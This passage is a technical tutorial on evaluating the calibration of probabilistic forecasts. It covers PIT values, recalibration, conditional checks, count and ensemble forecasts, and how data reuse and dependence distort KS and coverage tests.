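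Recalibration repairs a fault that every forecast shares. In the previous section's electricity example, the records held the higher of two peaks, so the PIT values had CDF u². Recalibration replaces F with F², which is the distribution of the higher peak.

Recalibration can produce uniform PIT values without correcting a fault that varies between cases. The sign-biased forecaster, for example, issues N(−μ, 1) when the truth is N(μ, 1). Its PIT values have CDF Φ(z/√5), where z is the standard normal quantile of u, so the recalibrated forecast is N(−μ, 5). This forecast has uniform PIT values and exact coverage at every level, but it still predicts cold on warm days, and its intervals are 2.2 times as wide as the ideal forecaster's. Recalibration lowers the expected CRPS from 1.39 to 1.26, which is still worse than the climatological forecaster's 0.80.

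*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) measures how much this happens in practice, using 55 datasets and 14 forecasting models pretrained on large collections of time series. Its pooled error is the average gap between each quantile level from 10% to 90% and the share of outcomes below the predicted quantile. Its conditional error makes the same comparison among cases where the model predicts similar values for the quantile. For the model TiRex, the pooled error averages 5.0 percentage points and the conditional error 11.6. Some of the difference comes from separating the steps of the forecast horizon, and part of the rest is estimation noise, which the paper measures and subtracts.

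The errors that cancel are large. When Salesforce's Moirai-Small predicted high pollution, 27% of outcomes fell below its 10% quantile. When Amazon's Chronos-T5-Small predicted slow traffic in Seattle, 29% of speeds exceeded its 90% quantile. High predictions were too high and low ones too low, yet both models looked well calibrated over all cases.

The paper then recalibrated the models on the earliest 20% of the forecasts and checked them on the rest. The pooled error fell by 37% and the conditional error by 15%. The gain was large where all the forecasts had the same fault. For example, coverage of Chronos-2's 90% intervals on daily Seattle traffic rose from 77% to 91%. For the pollution and slow-traffic forecasts, the value-dependent pattern barely changed.

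The paper also proves that a single recalibration map can remove the pooled error if the pooled coverage curve is continuous. The map cannot remove errors that differ between steps of the horizon. Suppose 40% of outcomes fall below the median of the one-day-ahead forecasts and 60% fall below the median of the ten-day-ahead forecasts. The pooled share is 50%, and any map that moves one of the two shares towards 50% moves the other away from it.

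It also shows that removing the pooled error can raise the conditional error by almost 50 points. This can happen because recalibration exposes an existing error without fixing it. Suppose narrow and wide forecasts are equally common and all have the same median. For the narrow ones, 98% of outcomes fall below the median and the rest just above it. For the wide ones, all outcomes fall well above it. Grouping cases by predicted median puts everything in one group, where the share below is 49% and the error is one point. Recalibration raises the quoted medians slightly to bring the pooled share to 50%. The narrow and wide forecasts now have different quoted medians, and grouping by those gives shares of 100% and 0%, an error of 50 points in each group.

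Forecasts can also mislead a user who cares about one threshold, such as a flood level. *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* (2026) constructs forecasts that have exactly uniform PIT values and give the right probability of exceeding the threshold but are wrong about how far outcomes exceed it. This is possible because the threshold falls at different PIT values for different forecasts.

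### Checks within groups

Tsyplakov gives a general method for finding such errors. If a forecast is calibrated with respect to some information, the indicator that u ≤ p, minus p, must be uncorrelated with every function of that information. Choosing a function that is 1 in one group of cases and 0 elsewhere amounts to checking coverage in that group. The function determines which errors the check can detect, as the forecasters above illustrate. The table gives the result of each check in a large sample, counting only errors that the pooled checks miss.

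| Forecaster | Average forecast against all outcomes | Groups by predicted spread | Groups by forecast median | PIT values regressed on the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climatological | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| Unfocused | fails | passes | fails | passes |
| Hamill's | fails | fails | fails | passes |
| Constant function | fails | passes | fails | fails |

Valentin recommends grouping forecasts by predicted spread, because a model can be overconfident where it reports low uncertainty and too cautious where it reports high uncertainty, which is a dangerous combination.

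1. Sort the cases by the predicted standard deviation.
2. Cut them into three to ten groups of about equal size.
3. Run the coverage or KS check inside each group.
4. Divide the error rate by the number of groups. The groups share no outcomes, so if the outcomes are independent this correction costs almost nothing.

Within each group, the mean squared error of the forecast means should also match the predicted variance. For Hamill's forecaster, it is 1.25 when the predicted variance is 1, and 1.00 when the predicted variance is 1.69. The 50% intervals cover 44.9% of outcomes in the first group and 61.9% in the second. With 10,000 cases, these coverages are 8 and 14 standard errors away from 50%, but the KS test does not reject uniformity on the same data.

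Testing groups separately leaves a smaller sample in each. If a forecaster's 90% intervals cover 83% of outcomes, a single test on 100 outcomes rejects calibration 55% of the time. If those 100 outcomes are one of three groups, the corrected test of that group rejects calibration only about a third of the time.

The pattern seen in the time-series models also appears when forecasts are grouped by their median. When the unfocused forecaster's median is 2, μ is either 1.5 or 2.5. The lower value is about seven times as likely, so the median is usually too high, and 65% of outcomes fall below it.

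Groups must depend only on what was known before the outcome. Grouping by the outcome itself makes good forecasts look bad. For example, among cases where the outcome turned out to be 2, the ideal forecaster's median PIT value is 0.84.

### Regressing PIT values on the inputs

With several continuous inputs, groups become too small or too many, and a regression can replace them. A forecast is correct at an input x exactly when the PIT values are uniform at that x. Dey, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Conditionally Calibrated Predictive Distributions by Probability-Probability Map*, base their Cal-PIT method on this fact. Their main application is estimating from images how far away galaxies are, where a forecast that ignores the image can still have uniform PIT values overall.

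Cal-PIT computes PIT values on data not used to fit the model. For many levels γ, it records whether each PIT value is at or below γ and regresses this indicator on the inputs and γ, for example with a neural network whose output can only increase with γ. This gives an estimate r(γ; x) of the probability that a PIT value at input x is at or below γ. If the forecasts are right, r(γ; x) = γ everywhere. Plotting r against γ at a chosen x gives a local version of the PIT plot, in which bias and wrong width produce the same shapes as in the ordinary plot.

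The same function corrects the forecasts by replacing F(y | x) with r(F(y | x); x). For the climatological forecaster, the exact function is r(γ; μ) = Φ(√2·z − μ), where z is the standard normal quantile of γ. Substituting the forecast CDF Φ(y/√2) for γ gives Φ(y − μ), which is the ideal forecast.

This depends on estimating r well. With few cases or many inputs, the regression may miss a real pattern or fit a spurious one, so the corrected forecasts need to be checked on further data. *Trustworthy Predictive Distributions for Tail Events with Semiparametric Diagnostic Transport Maps* (2026) simplifies the estimation by assuming a parametric family for the PIT distribution at each input, so only its parameters vary with x. Other methods, which *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration* (2026) reviews, recalibrate conditionally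 on the original forecast to aim for auto-calibration.

An analyst who wants only a diagnosis can start with a much simpler method, plotting the PIT values against each input. For the climatological forecaster, the correlation between u and μ is 0.69, which a few dozen cases would be enough to show. For the constant function, the plot is a straight line from 1 down to 0. Plotting u against μ shows nothing about the unfocused forecaster or Hamill's, because their errors are unrelated to μ. A plot of u against the difference between the forecast median and μ would show the errors of both.

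### Proper scores beside the table

Checking calibration within groups finds only the errors that show up in the chosen groups. A proper score doesn't require choosing groups, because the true distribution has the lowest expected penalty, whatever form the errors take.

Scores can also be far more sensitive. The expected log score of Hamill's forecaster is 0.10 worse than the ideal forecaster's, and the difference in a single case has a standard deviation of 0.44. With about 150 cases, a paired comparison has an 80% chance of separating the two, whereas the KS cutoff does not fall to the size of the pooled error until there are about 180,000 cases.

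That comparison uses the ideal forecaster as the rival, which is not available in practice. No fixed score marks a good forecast, since 0.56 m/s may be excellent for one wind site and poor for another. However, an analyst can nearly always build a climatological forecast from past outcomes alone and use it as the rival. Its CRPS here is 0.80, which is better than the 1.26 of the recalibrated sign-biased forecaster. Showing that climatology itself can be improved requires building a forecast that uses the inputs.

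A forecast's score is not enough to tell what is wrong with it either. Tsyplakov shows that the expected score, written as a penalty, is the sum of two parts. The first is the expected score that would remain if each forecast were replaced by the distribution that outcomes actually follow when that forecast is issued, and the second is the penalty for miscalibration. The climatological forecaster has no miscalibration penalty, so its whole excess of 0.35 in expected log score over the ideal forecaster comes from ignoring μ. Anyone who knew the recalibrated sign-biased forecaster's forecast could work out μ exactly, so its whole excess of 0.70 in CRPS over the ideal forecaster comes from miscalibration, even though its PIT values are uniform.

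## Outcomes that are counts, and forecasts given as samples or quantiles

The proof that PIT values are uniform assumes that the forecast CDF has no jumps. The CDF of a count, such as daily hospital admissions, rises only in jumps. Many forecasters also supply only simulated draws or a few quantiles instead of a CDF. In both cases the PIT can take only certain values, and a KS test that doesn't account for this will reject good forecasts and sometimes rate worse ones as better.

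### The plain PIT of a count

Suppose nightly emergency admissions to a small hospital follow a Poisson distribution with mean 2, and the forecaster issues exactly that distribution every night.

| Admissions y | Probability | Plain PIT, F(y) | Range from F(y−1) to F(y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5% | 0.135 | 0 to 0.135 |
| 1 | 27.1% | 0.406 | 0.135 to 0.406 |
| 2 | 27.1% | 0.677 | 0.406 to 0.677 |
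| 3 | 18.0% | 0.857 | 0.677 to 0.857 |
| 4 | 9.0% | 0.947 | 0.857 to 0.947 |
| 5 or more | 5.3% | 0.983 or more | 0.947 to 1 |

No PIT value can lie between 0.406 and 0.677, so just below 0.677 the share of PIT values to the left is still 40.6%, a gap of 0.271 from the uniform distribution. *Assessment of Regression Models with Discrete Outcomes Using Quasi-Empirical Residual Distribution Functions* (2019) proves more generally that, for a correct forecast and any s between 0 and 1, the chance that F(Y) is at most s equals s if s is one of the values F(k) and is less than s otherwise.

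If the forecast is correct and never changes, the long-run KS distance is therefore the largest probability the forecast gives to any single count. With 100 nights, the KS test rejects this correct forecast more than 99% of the time. The mean PIT value is 0.60, so the histogram also makes the forecasts look too low. The problem shrinks as counts grow. For a Poisson distribution with mean 100, the distance is 0.040, and the KS cutoff falls to that level only at about 1,160 outcomes.

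A single jump can cause the same problem. The PIT tutorial from the scores package replaces every negative outcome with zero, as if the quantity were rainfall, and adjusts the correct forecasts to match. If the jump at zero is ignored, about 19% of outcomes land in the top tenth of the forecast distributions, because the forecast probability of zero was above 90% on many dry days, which put the PIT value above 0.9.

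### The randomized PIT

The usual repair spreads each outcome over the range in the last column of the table. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017), in *Verification*, give the formula for any forecast with a discrete part:

u = F(y−) + V · (F(y) − F(y−)),

where F(y−) is the forecast probability of an outcome strictly below y, and V is a fresh random number, uniform between 0 and 1. For counts F(y−) is F(y−1). For a continuous forecast the bracket is zero and the plain PIT returns.

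If the forecast is right, u is exactly uniform. The count k occurs with probability p(k), and u is then spread evenly over a range of length p(k), so its density is p(k)/p(k) = 1 on every range. If the true probability of k is g(k) instead, the density on that range is g(k)/p(k). This is the same ratio as in the continuous case, so the histogram shapes can be interpreted in the same way.

Randomization adds noise, so an analyst who reruns the check on the same outcomes with a different random seed gets different PIT values. For 100 nights in the example, the share of randomized PIT values between 0.25 and 0.75 has a standard error of 5.0 points. The seed alone contributes a standard deviation of about 3.3 points, which accounts for 44% of the variance. A p-value near 5% can easily cross 5% from one run to the next. *Goodness of Fit of Probabilistic Regression Models*, a guide to diagnostic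 plots in R that traces the method to papers by Smith in 1985 and by Dunn and Smyth in 1996, fixes the seed in its example and draws ten sets of values. Fixing the seed makes the result reproducible, but the choice of seed is still arbitrary, so the write-up should include the spread over the repeated draws.

### Averaging instead of drawing

Claudia Czado, Tilmann Gneiting and Leonhard Held proposed in 2009 to average over V instead of drawing it at random. Each outcome then contributes a CDF that is 0 up to F(y−1) and rises linearly to 1 at F(y). The mean of these CDFs over all outcomes replaces the empirical CDF of the PIT values. The function *pit_histogram_sample* in the R package scoringutils uses this method by default for counts, according to its help page. The page misprints the formula for the randomized alternative, starting from F(y) instead of F(y−1), which would produce PIT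 values above 1.

Paul and Meyer supply another R function for the averaged histogram, with an example from the 2009 paper. The program draws 200 counts from a negative binomial distribution with mean 5 and variance 17.5. One forecaster issues a Poisson distribution with the same mean but a variance of 5. In the long run, the lowest tenth of that forecaster's histogram holds 29% of the total and the highest tenth holds 20%, a U shape typical of forecasts that are too narrow.

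The averaged curve varies less by chance than the empirical CDF of n independent PIT values, because averaging removes the variance due to the random seed. The 1.36/√n cutoff is therefore too high, and a KS test that uses it rejects correct forecasts less than 5% of the time and loses power. To get a proper cutoff, an analyst can simulate many sets of outcomes from the forecasts, recompute the distance for each set, and take the value that 5% of these distances exceed.

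### Yang's double PIT

Yang (2024), in *Double Probability Integral Transform Residuals for Regression Models with Discrete Outcomes*, objects that randomizing adds artificial noise, and uses a second transform instead. The plain PIT of a count is not uniform, but a correct model implies a particular distribution for it, and applying the CDF of that distribution to the PIT produces a uniform variable. The calculation has three steps for each case.

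1. Compute a = F(y) from the case's own forecast.
2. For every other case, find the largest count at which that case's forecast CDF is no higher than a, and record the CDF there (0 if there is no such count).
3. Average the recorded values.

The average estimates the probability that a correct model produces a plain PIT value of a or less. The method uses no random numbers, but it works only if the forecasts vary smoothly from case to case, which for a regression model requires at least one continuous input. In the hospital example, the forecast never changes, so step 2 returns a every time and the double PIT equals the plain PIT.

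When an outcome has a highest possible value, F(y) is 1 for every case that takes that value, so these cases need a further correction. Yang computes their residuals with a separate formula that starts from the forecast probability of zero, then combines them with the other residuals. Yang also finds that plots of these residuals against the inputs are uninformative, and adds another diagnostic for errors in the mean. *Assessment Tools for Regression Models with Discrete and Semicontinuous Outcomes*, by Yang and Lee, provides the R code and formal tests.

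Forecasts can pass the double PIT check and fail the randomized one. Resin and colleagues construct three equally common forecasts for an outcome with values 1, 2 and 3. One of them gives the value 1 a probability of 50%, yet 1 never occurs after that forecast. The set passes the double PIT check exactly but fails every other notion of calibration they test, including uniformity of the randomized PIT. They also construct forecasts that pass the randomized check and fail the double PIT check. Passing the double PIT check guarantees that the forecasts are right case by case only if the outcomes are yes-or-no.

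### Why intervals for counts cover too much

The p-quantile of a count is, by convention, the smallest value at which F reaches p. The forecast probability below the lower end of a central 90% interval is then less than 5%, and the probability above the upper end is at most 5%. The interval from a correct forecast therefore covers at least 90% of outcomes, and usually more. The table shows the long-run coverage of the correct Poisson forecasts under three rules for outcomes equal to an end of the interval.

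| Nominal coverage | Interval | Ends count as inside | Ends count as outside | Share of randomized PIT values in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 3 | 72.2% | 27.1% | 50% |
| 80% | 0 to 4 | 94.7% | 72.2% | 80% |
| 90% | 0 to 5 | 98.3% | 81.2% | 90% |
| 95% | 0 to 5 | 98.3% | 81.2% | 95% |

The same perfect forecasts look far too cautious if the code checks the ends of the interval with "less than or equal to", and badly overconfident if it uses "less than". An interval normally includes its ends, so the third column shows the coverage users get, but 90% is the wrong figure to compare it with.

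Excess coverage can hide overconfidence. Suppose the forecaster still issues the Poisson distribution with mean 2, but admissions follow a negative binomial distribution with the same mean and a variance of 3. The forecast variance is a third too small, yet the 90% interval covers 95.8% of nights. This coverage should be compared with the probability that the forecast gave to the interval, F(5) = 98.3%, rather than with 90%. Over 500 nights, coverage falls short of that probability by 4.5 standard errors. A coverage table for counts therefore needs one more column, with this probability averaged over all the forecasts.

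Resin and colleagues give a condition that allows for ties without randomizing. For each level p, the share of outcomes strictly below the forecast p-quantile should be at most p, and the share at or below it should be at least p. The hospital's forecast 25% quantile is 1 admission. Admissions fall below 1 on 13.5% of nights and at or below 1 on 40.6%, so the forecast passes at this level. Many wrong forecasts would also pass, because the two shares are 27 points apart.

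### Forecasts given as draws

Some forecasts are sets of m simulated outcomes, such as weather ensembles or draws from a Bayesian predictive distribution. The natural PIT value is the share of the m draws at or below the actual outcome, which can only be 0, 1/m, 2/m, ..., 1. If the outcome is continuous and behaves like one more independent draw, it is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 places in the sorted list, so each of these PIT values has probability 1/(m + 1).

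That distribution puts probability 1/(m + 1) exactly at 0, where the continuous uniform CDF is still 0, so the KS distance of a calibrated forecaster tends to 1/(m + 1) instead of 0 as the number of outcomes grows. With nine draws, that limit is 0.10. The KS cutoff falls to 0.10 at about 185 outcomes, so with more outcomes than that the test will usually reject calibrated forecasts.

The long-run distance can fall below 1/(m + 1) only if the forecasts are miscalibrated. Its lowest possible value is 1/(2m), or 0.056 for nine draws, which requires about half as many outcomes at each extreme as calibrated forecasts would give. Forecasts that are too wide cause this kind of shortfall. The same arithmetic holds for nine quantiles at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%. If outcomes are normal and the nine quantiles come from a normal forecast 20% too wide, the long-run distance is 0.069, compared with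 0.10 for a calibrated forecast, so ranking methods by this distance can favor forecasts that are too wide.

Intervals built from draws have a related problem. If the forecast is calibrated, the range of 20 draws covers 19/21 of outcomes, or 90.5%, because an outcome falls outside it by taking the lowest or highest of 21 equally likely places. In general, the interval from the i-th to the j-th of m sorted draws covers (j − i)/(m + 1) of outcomes. The range of 19 draws is therefore an exact 90% interval, while the interval from the 5th to the 95th of 100 draws covers 89.1%.

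Randomizing as for counts does not help here, because the CDF built from the draws jumps at the draws and not at the outcome, so F(y−) and F(y) are the same. Säilynoja, Bürkner and Vehtari caution that successive draws from a Markov chain are dependent, so the analyst must thin the chain first, or the PIT values will not be uniform even for a correct model. The analyst also needs a separate set of draws for each outcome, as they assume, because PIT values computed from one shared set are dependent.

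### Ranks instead of PIT values

The rank histogram, the ensemble counterpart of the PIT histogram, counts how often the outcome takes each of the m + 1 possible ranks among the m draws. If the forecasts are calibrated, each bar should hold 1/(m + 1) of the cases. The scores tutorial *Rank Histogram* uses ten draws per forecast and 100,000 outcomes. The outer bars hold about 9% each for the calibrated forecaster, matching the expected 1/11, and 14% each when the draws come from a distribution whose standard deviation is too small by a factor of 1.3. When the outcome ties with several draws, as on dry days when both are zero, the software divides the case evenly among the ranks it could take.

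A KS-type distance follows from the same counts.

1. For each outcome, let r be the number of draws below it. If some draws equal the outcome, add a random whole number between 0 and the number of ties.
2. For each j from 1 to m, find the share of outcomes with r less than j.
3. Subtract j/(m + 1), and take the largest difference in absolute value.

For quantile forecasts, the share in step 2 is the share of outcomes below the j-th quantile, and that quantile's level replaces j/(m + 1). The corrected distance tends to zero for a calibrated forecaster and to 0.044 for the forecaster who is 20% too wide, so the calibrated forecaster again has the smaller distance. The 1.36/√n cutoff is now slightly too high, because the distance is computed at only m points. The simultaneous bands of Säilynoja and colleagues are valid at exactly these points. Simulation-based calibration, a check on Bayesian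 software, uses ranks of the same kind.

To use a standard KS routine, an analyst can instead give it (r + V)/(m + 1), with V uniform as before. This value is continuous and uniform under calibration, but it again depends on the random seed. No correction can recover information that the forecaster left out. For example, nine quantiles from 10% to 90% do not specify a 95% interval.

### An uncorrected distance in a software package

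The function *kdiagram.utils.calculate_calibration_error*, in the k-diagram Python package for plotting forecast uncertainty, computes each PIT value as the share of predicted quantiles at or below the outcome. It then returns the KS distance between the PIT values and the continuous uniform distribution. Forecasts given as a finite set of quantiles cannot reach a distance of 0, which the documentation describes as perfect calibration. With the 19 quantiles in the documentation's example, from 5% to 95%, a calibrated forecaster's distance tends to 0.05 as the number of outcomes grows.

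The formula also does not use the levels of the quantiles. If a forecaster supplies only the 2.5%, 50% and 97.5% quantiles, 2.5% of PIT values are 0 under perfect calibration, and the next possible value is 1/3. The distance therefore tends to 1/3 − 0.025 ≈ 0.31.

The example is also faulty because its "well-calibrated" forecasts are normal distributions centred on the outcomes themselves, which no forecaster could know. Every outcome is therefore the median of its forecast, so every PIT value is the same and the distance should be 10/19, or 0.53. The documentation shows 0.034, which that code cannot produce. Tabulating the share of outcomes below each quantile is a better way to check the calibration of quantile forecasts.

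### Days alive and out of hospital

Several of these problems arise in *Predicting days alive and out of hospital using ordinal-binning gradient-boosting regression* (Roesler, Boyle and colleagues, 2026), which forecasts how many of the 90 days after an operation a patient in New Zealand will spend alive and out of hospital. The day of the operation counts as a hospital day, so the outcome runs from 0 to 89. Of the 168,750 test patients, all from 2024, 21.3% had 89 days and 1.0% had 0, while only 34 patients had 1 day.

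Their model, OrdBoost, predicts probabilities for 12 ranges of days, with separate ranges for 0 and 89, and joins them into a CDF that rises almost vertically at 89. They compared it with NGBoost, an existing method whose distributions extend past both ends of the scale. For the PIT they followed a 2022 method by Robert Taggart, which treats the PIT of an outcome at a jump as uniformly distributed between F(y−) and F(y). This extends the averaging approach to forecasts that are only partly discrete.

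Roesler and colleagues summarise the PIT values by the α score, the area between their CDF and the diagonal. It was 0.055 for OrdBoost and 0.133 for NGBoost. This area is the average gap and the KS distance is the largest gap, so OrdBoost's KS distance is at least 0.055, more than 16 times the usual cutoff for a sample of this size. NGBoost's PIT histogram had a hump, which indicates forecasts that are too wide. OrdBoost's PIT values were concentrated towards 1, which they attribute to forecasts that are too low.

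Part of that slope may come from how the PIT was calculated. Days between 1 and 88 are also whole numbers, but the paper describes the adjustment only for 0 and 89, and OrdBoost's CDF climbs steadily in between. An outcome of 87 would then get F(87), the top of the range from F(86) to F(87), which pushes PIT values towards 1 as in the hospital admissions example. Some of the bias is probably real, because the average forecast CDF also lay above the CDF of the outcomes, and that comparison does not depend on how the PIT treats ties.

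OrdBoost's 95% intervals covered 97% of outcomes and were 26 days wide on average. Correct forecasts could have produced the same coverage, although Roesler and colleagues conclude that the intervals are too wide. For any patient with more than a 2.5% chance of 89 days, the interval's upper end is 89, the largest possible outcome. Correct intervals would then miss only on the low side, at most 2.5% of the time, and so cover at least 97.5% of outcomes. NGBoost's 60% intervals covered 90% of outcomes. Missing only on the low side would explain coverage of 80%, so some of the excess probably arises because the intervals are too wide, as the hump in its histogram also suggests. Averaging the probability that each patient's forecast assigned to its own interval would have shown how much of the extra coverage came from ties.

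## Reused data and dependent forecasts

The KS cutoff of 1.36/√n and the binomial standard error √(p(1−p)/n) both assume that the forecasts were made without using the outcomes and that the PIT values are independent. Many real checks break one of these assumptions because analysts test a model on the data they fitted it to, compare a year of outcomes with a single historical sample, or issue a twelve-month-ahead forecast every month. A perfect forecaster can then fail a 5% test a third of the time, or almost never.

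The direction of the error depends on how a share varies when outcomes are related. Let each of n outcomes have probability p of falling in some range of PIT values, such as the lower half. If c is the average covariance between the in-or-out indicators of two outcomes, the share inside the range has variance

p(1−p)/n + (1 − 1/n)·c.

When c is negative, the shares vary less than the binomial formula implies, so tests reject good forecasts too rarely. A positive c has the opposite effect. The first term is of size 1/n, so a covariance of that size is enough to matter. With 100 outcomes, an average correlation of −0.0064 between pairs cuts the standard error by 40%.

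### Parameters fitted to the checked data

Suppose an analyst fits a normal distribution to 100 outcomes and then computes the PIT values of the same outcomes. In *Nonparametric Block Bootstrap Kolmogorov-Smirnov Goodness-of-Fit Test*, Chandy, Schifano and colleagues (2025) write the gap between the empirical and fitted CDFs as the gap under the true parameters minus the change in the forecast CDF caused by fitting. These two parts largely cancel because fitting moves the forecast towards the sample. If the sample runs high, the fitted mean does too, so about half of the outcomes still fall below it. The standard error of that share is 0.30/√n, compared with 0.50/√n for a forecast fixed in advance.

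The KS cutoff is also lower when the distribution's parameters are fitted to the same outcomes. Lilliefors (1967) simulated the KS distance for normal samples with fitted mean and variance to produce a new table of cutoffs. Dallal and Wilkinson (1986), in *An Analytic Approximation to the Distribution of Lilliefors's Test Statistic for Normality*, corrected the table and added a formula. The 5% cutoff is about 0.89/√n, or 0.089 for 100 outcomes, compared with 0.136 under the usual rule. This cutoff applies only to the normal distribution with both parameters fitted. Perktold's (2011) code for the Python library statsmodels has separate functions for normal and exponential distributions.

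An analyst who keeps the usual cutoff will almost never reject. In a simulation on R-bloggers (2021), the ordinary KS test gave a p-value of 0.05 or less in only 0.012% of normal samples with fitted parameters. *A Cautionary Note on the Use of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov Test for Normality* warns climate researchers that the problem persists in large samples. Both parts of the gap shrink at the rate 1/√n, so more data does not make the usual cutoff valid. *Empirical distribution of k-word matches in biological sequences* (2008) drew 10,000 samples of 2,500 values each and found the p-values heavily skewed towards 1.

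That paper also tested samples from a gamma distribution with mean 10 and variance 1 for normality. The gamma CDF differs from that of N(10, 1) by at most 0.013. For 2,500 outcomes, the usual cutoff is 0.027 and the Lilliefors cutoff is 0.018, so using the usual cutoff by mistake makes the test much less likely to detect the skewness.

Coverage tables have the same fault. For a normal distribution with fitted mean and standard deviation, the variance of empirical coverage at level λ is approximately

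[λ(1−λ) − 2z²φ(z)²] / n,

where z is the half-width of the interval in standard deviations and φ is the standard normal density. With 100 outcomes, the standard error at nominal 90% is 1.8 points instead of 3.0, and at nominal 50% it is 4.0 instead of 5.0. A binomial test at either level therefore rejects a correct model less than 5% of the time.

Fitting a forecast to the same outcomes used to check it can hide some errors completely. The narrow forecaster who issues N(0, 1) when outcomes come from N(0, 1.2²) fails a KS test with enough data. If the analyst first fits the standard deviation to those outcomes, the estimate will be about 1.2, and the check can then detect only a wrong shape.

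### Models that follow the data closely

The distortion grows with the flexibility of the model. In one example, a linear regression with 50 coefficients is fitted to 100 outcomes with randomly drawn inputs and noise of standard deviation 1. Each forecast is a normal distribution with the regression's prediction as its mean and a standard deviation of 1. On the data used for fitting, the errors have a standard deviation of about 0.71, and the 90% intervals cover about 98% of outcomes. On new cases, the errors have a standard deviation of about 1.4, and 90% intervals built the same way cover about 75%.

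Interpolating models are the extreme case of reusing data. At each observed input, a Gaussian process fitted to exact observations puts all its probability on the observed value, so every prediction interval shrinks to that value and contains it. Pion and Vazquez point out that coverage on the model's own data is therefore 100% at every nominal level and carries no information about coverage elsewhere. They add that leave-one-out cross-validation avoids this but introduces bias and dependence.

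### Leave-one-out PIT values

Leave-one-out cross-validation forecasts each outcome from a model fitted to all the others. In the regression above, the resulting 90% intervals cover about 75% of the outcomes, close to their coverage on new cases. Each outcome no longer directly influences its own forecast, but it still influences the forecasts for all the others.

Reusing data makes the PIT values dependent. In the simplest case, the forecast for each outcome is centred on the mean of the other n − 1 outcomes, so the forecast error is n/(n−1) times the outcome's distance from the overall mean. These errors always sum to zero, and any two have correlation −1/(n−1). One unusually high outcome raises the forecasts for all the others, so those outcomes fall lower in their forecast distributions. The empirical CDF of the PIT values therefore stays closer to the diagonal than it would for independent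 values.

Tesso and Vehtari study this dependence for Bayesian models in general. They show that uncertainty in the fitted parameters couples the PIT values. The coupling between any two is of order 1/n and is stronger when the model has many effective parameters relative to the data. They describe the effect as vanishing in large samples, which is true of any single pair, but the number of pairs grows as n², so the effect on a KS test need not vanish. For a normal model with unknown mean and variance, each leave-one-out PIT value differs from the one computed on the fitted data by order 1/n, which is negligible beside 1/√n. The KS cutoff for leave-one-out values is therefore also about 0.89/√n in large samples.

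Their simulations agree with this for the KS test. They generated data in 50 groups, fitted a correct model with a smooth curve and a separate level for each group, and used 5,000 data sets per setting. A test with the right error rate would reject 5% of the data sets.

| Spline functions in the model | Outcomes | KS | Anderson–Darling | POT-C | PIET-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 500 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 4.8% |
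| 24 | 500 | 0.0% | 1.9% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 6 | 500 | 0.0% | 3.2% | 3.9% | 5.0% |
| 12 | 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 5.0% |
| 12 | 750 | 0.1% | 5.6% | 6.8% | 5.2% |

Two of the three proposed tests, POT-C and PIET-C, compute a p-value for each PIT value and then combine the p-values by a method that tolerates dependence.

1. POT-C sorts the PIT values. The i-th smallest of n independent uniform values has a Beta(i, n+1−i) distribution, which gives a two-sided p-value for each position.
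2. PIET-C leaves the values unsorted and gives each PIT value u the p-value 2·min(u, 1−u).
3. Either test converts every p-value into tan((0.5 − p)π), which has a standard Cauchy distribution if the p-value is uniform.
4. It averages the results and rejects at the 5% level if the average exceeds 6.3. The extreme tail of such an average is nearly the same whatever the correlations between the terms.

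The p-value in PIET-C is one minus the folded PIT, so the test responds to outcomes far out in either tail without distinguishing between the two tails. This explains its results in power simulations with 250 outcomes and a normal model. PIET-C was far better than the competing methods when the data had heavy tails, but the power of the proposed tests dropped to zero when the data had lighter tails than the model. Tesso and Vehtari recommend POT-C as the default and PIET-C only for tail errors. POT-C rejected correct models at rates from 0.4% to 6.8%, so it is still too lenient when the model is complex.

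A faster alternative to cross-validation is to compute all the PIT values from one parameter vector drawn at random from the posterior distribution. In these simulations, this method rejected 4.4% to 6.0% of correct models. It works because fitting removes some of the chance variation in the PIT values, and the random draw adds the same amount back. However, the result depends on which vector is drawn.

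### One shared reference sample

Banks often forecast tomorrow's profit or loss with the distribution of past returns. Each new outcome's PIT value is its percentile in a reference sample of perhaps 252 trading days. Lis (2026), in *Why Empirical p-Values Are Not Uniform*, notes that the European Central Bank recommends PIT checks for validating banks' internal risk models, and examines what happens when all outcomes share one reference sample.

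The reference sample is itself random, so its quantiles are slightly wrong, and they are wrong in the same way for every outcome. The gap between the empirical CDF of the PIT values and the diagonal therefore comes from both the chance variation of the m test outcomes, of size 1/√m, and the error of the n reference values, of size 1/√n. Lis shows that the KS distance then behaves like the two-sample KS statistic and confirms this with 2,000 simulations. The variation grows from √(1/m) to √(1/m + 1/n).

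With 252 reference values and 252 test values, the variation is √2 times what the one-sample test assumes. The usual cutoff, 1.358/√m, therefore corresponds to a value of 1.358/√2 = 0.960 on Kolmogorov's scale. Putting this into his formula gives

2(e^(−2·0.960²) − e^(−8·0.960²) + …) = 2(0.1581 − 0.0006) ≈ 0.31.

A test meant to reject 5% of the time rejects about 31% of the time when the reference and test values come from the same distribution. The correct cutoff is 1.36·√(1/252 + 1/252) = 0.121. A longer reference sample lowers the false-alarm rate slowly, and the rate is still about 10% with four times as many reference values as test values. More test values raise it, to about 85% with 252 reference and 1,000 test values.

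Whether these are false alarms depends on what is being tested. Once the bank has chosen its reference sample, the forecast is a fixed distribution that differs a little from the true one, so a one-sample test that detects the difference is correct. The two-sample cutoff instead tests whether the new outcomes come from the same distribution as the old ones. The same choice arises for any model fitted once and checked on new data, including in a simulation study where test points share one fit. If an analyst fits a normal distribution to half of a data set and checks it on the other half, the share of test points below the forecast median has a standard error of 0.64/√m, which includes uncertainty from both the test points and the fitted mean.

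Most of the problem goes away when each outcome has its own independent reference sample, as with weather ensembles, because the samples' errors average out. Lis finds that the variation is then close to that of exact PIT values.

### Rolling windows

Many risk managers compare each outcome with the preceding n outcomes and move the window forward a day at a time. Each outcome receives a PIT value and then joins the reference sample for later outcomes. A high outcome gets a high PIT value and lowers the PIT values of the outcomes that follow it, so the errors offset each other. Lis finds that this offsetting reduces the variation slightly when the test period is much shorter than the window and strongly when the two are similar in length.

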